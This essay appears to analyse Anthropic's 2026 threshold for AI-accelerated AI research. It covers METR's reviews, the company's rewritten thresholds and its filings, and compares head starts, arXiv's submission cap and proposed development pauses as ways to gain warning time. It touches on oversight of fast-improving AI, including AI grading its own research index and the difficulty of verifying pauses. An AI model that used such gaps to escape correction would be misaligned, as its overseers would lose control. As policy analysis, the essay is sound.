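AI companies have written triggers into their safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safety measures to capability thresholds, one of which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) gives the current wording. Anthropic reaches this threshold if a model could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company will "observe or expect" a doubled pace of improvement, meaning two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring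 further acceleration.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its tests were saturated, so it relied on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. If 16 people picked at random all agree, as many as one in six of their colleagues could still disagree. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a no.

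In May, METR called the report's evidence inadequate. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all the research itself. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It asked Anthropic to report metrics that would change earlier.

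The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had updated the threshold by August. Anthropic judged that it had sped up by less than a factor of two and so had not reached the threshold. It was less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

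Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said its models might give attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. A company may have good reasons to improve a definition, but outsiders get little assurance from a threshold that the company can rewrite when its models are close to meeting it.

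In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the line by 15 July. Zinner reports that the private figures behind the August report implied a speed-up of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the line had not been crossed by then.

Anthropic's filings changed within weeks as it prepared to sell shares to the public. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future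 models.

### Was the warning usable?

METR estimates that the acceleration at Anthropic began around October 2025. The company declared the threshold met about 13 months later, nearly four months after the date by which METR thinks the company may have crossed it. Zinner found the declaration only in the filing and found no separate announcement.

A trigger based on observed progress has an unavoidable delay, because confirming that the rate has doubled can take about six months. The words "or expect" avoid this delay by letting Anthropic act on a forecast. But Anthropic has not published the forecast, so nobody outside the company can check the decision or apply the same rule to another company.

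The threshold of two also falls well inside METR's range for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Toby Ord gets only about 1.4 by treating the Mythos model as a one-off jump. A company that waited until the whole range was above two would still be waiting. Acting as soon as the top of the range reached two would have meant an earlier start but more false alarms.

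Companies have already taken precautions against other dangers that they could not rule out. Bengio and colleagues describe how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models in 2025 with extra safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, although the companies could neither prove nor rule out that the models were dangerous. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in 2026 because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities.

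Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which changes earlier than test scores, grades AI's role in the company's AI research from no involvement to full autonomy. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share Claude leads under human oversight rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work. If those shares measure working time, and Claude did its 26% instantly, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would also require large gains in the work where AI only assists. A weakness of the index is that AI does much of the grading.

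Anthropic had some of its response ready. In February it set a goal of finding ways round its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. It met that goal on 6 October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

Anthropic took larger steps on 30 November, 20 days after the filing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 14-day wait before new frontier models could be used to help improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company also paused general releases of new frontier models and postponed training its next one from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional staff to safety work and had fixed over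 18,000 security flaws in its own systems.

Amodei said that Anthropic delayed training to hold itself to a higher standard, not in response to an incident. It is therefore unclear how much the threshold influenced these steps. They overlap with those planned in the policy for that point, especially on security, but in the November filing the company said only that it was "evaluating the implications". The trigger may have given Anthropic a reason to prepare early, but it gave everyone else almost no warning.

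### Head starts and stopgaps

An organisation that causes a sudden change can sometimes delay its effects. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could fix their software first. In the first weeks the model found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to *When AI builds itself*, and the bottleneck became repairing flaws rather than finding them. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

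Defenders therefore had about two months. How much that helped depends on how fast they could fix flaws. If they learned of 10,000 flaws at the start and fixed 3,000 a month, 4,000 would still be open after two months. A head start also lasts only until rivals catch up. In June Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. In the first half of 2026, the number of disclosed flaws rose much faster than the number attackers were known to have used. That is consistent with the head start having helped, but attacks may come later, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the programme.

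The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, had to react to a surge in submissions. The monthly total had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, which announced the limit, described it as a stopgap.

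Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education reported. That is an increase of 4.4% in a month, and a total that doubles in two years grows by about 3% a month, so the cap made no visible difference at first. One month is weak evidence, and the total might have grown faster without the cap. But a limit per person only restrains people who were submitting more than two papers, so it can't prevent a surge caused by many people each writing one more. The cap's advantages are that the server could introduce it quickly, can reverse it easily and didn't need a forecast to justify it.

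### The opposite bet

AI companies and their suppliers have mostly prepared for fast growth. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 12 times its annualized September revenue. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*, the company had $131 billion on hand before its share sale, which raised more than $81 billion. Together, these sums cover about a quarter of the commitments. If the payments were spread evenly over eight years, they would come to $100 billion a year, or 1.5 times the annualized September revenue. Anthropic can meet them only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep funding it.

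The companies that build the data centres do much of the borrowing. In November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, Reuters reports. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. At 5% interest, they would owe more than $15 billion a year in interest whether or not AI improves. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes it easier for trouble in one company to spread to others.

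The bet could be reasonable, because a company with too little computing power during a surge could permanently lose its market, like Pindyck's firm that waits and finds a competitor already there. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI. But the companies have spent on the assumption of one rate of progress, and they would regret it greatly if a plateau came.

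Debt could also cause the plateau. Leicht pointed out that investors may withdraw if profits disappoint, and progress would then slow in a way that test scores could not predict. The data centres would remain, and whoever bought them cheaply would have a computing overhang to use when the next method arrived, though chips lose their value within years.

### Slowing down to gain warning time

Everyone else could prepare more easily if AI developers went more slowly. Scripps News reports that on 12 September 2026 Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

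The organisation described earlier needs 15 months to prepare but gets only 13 months of warning when time horizons double every 4.3 months. If every leading company paused for six weeks, the warning would lengthen to a little over 14 months, which is still too short. If they all halved their pace, it would lengthen to 26 months. A pause by a single company helps only while no other company is as advanced.

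Amodei's main proposal is a compulsory version of the waiting period. He wants Congress to stop companies from using a new frontier model to develop others for 60 to 90 days. Suppose each model takes six weeks to build, roughly the gap between Anthropic's latest internal models, and developers can't start on the next one until they can use the last. The number of generations in a year then depends on the wait:

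| Time to build a model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 8.7 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 2 weeks | 26 | 13 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 1 day | 365 | 24 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

A waiting period matters most when AI shortens the time between models, because the wait stays the same length. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor for this reason. At today's pace, it probably has less effect than the table suggests, since developers can keep working with older models during the wait.

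Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* gives the strongest objection to a pause. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and whoever secretly continues may take the lead. If one careful company stops alone, it mainly changes who is in front. Amodei calls his company's six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are usually a few months apart. The delay uses up 12% to 23% of the six-to-12-month lead he sees over Chinese models.

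Voluntary support has not so far led to fewer model releases. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to the plan, reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in the same weeks. The article also quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that a regulator with the power to stop development could abuse it. Le Pogam adds that regulating companies that can afford armies of lawyers would let them write the rules and shut out newcomers.

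Other critics think Anthropic is doing too little. More than 1,000 people signed a statement led by the Center for AI Safety, accusing the company of racing towards superintelligence while weakening its safety commitments. Mowshowitz noted in October that Anthropic promised in its filing to let outside evaluators in regardless of what other companies did, but to slow down only if the whole industry did. The 14-day wait and the training delay go further than that promise, but both are voluntary and Anthropic can end them.

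Anthropic says it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. An agreement would have to specify what observation starts a pause, what condition ends it and who judges both. METR's researchers could not agree on whether one company had crossed one threshold, even with 11 weeks of access to its data. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most important for speeding up AI research are getting harder to measure. Arms-control treaties have solved comparable inspection problems, but by Anthropic's account the inspections and the trust behind them took decades to build.
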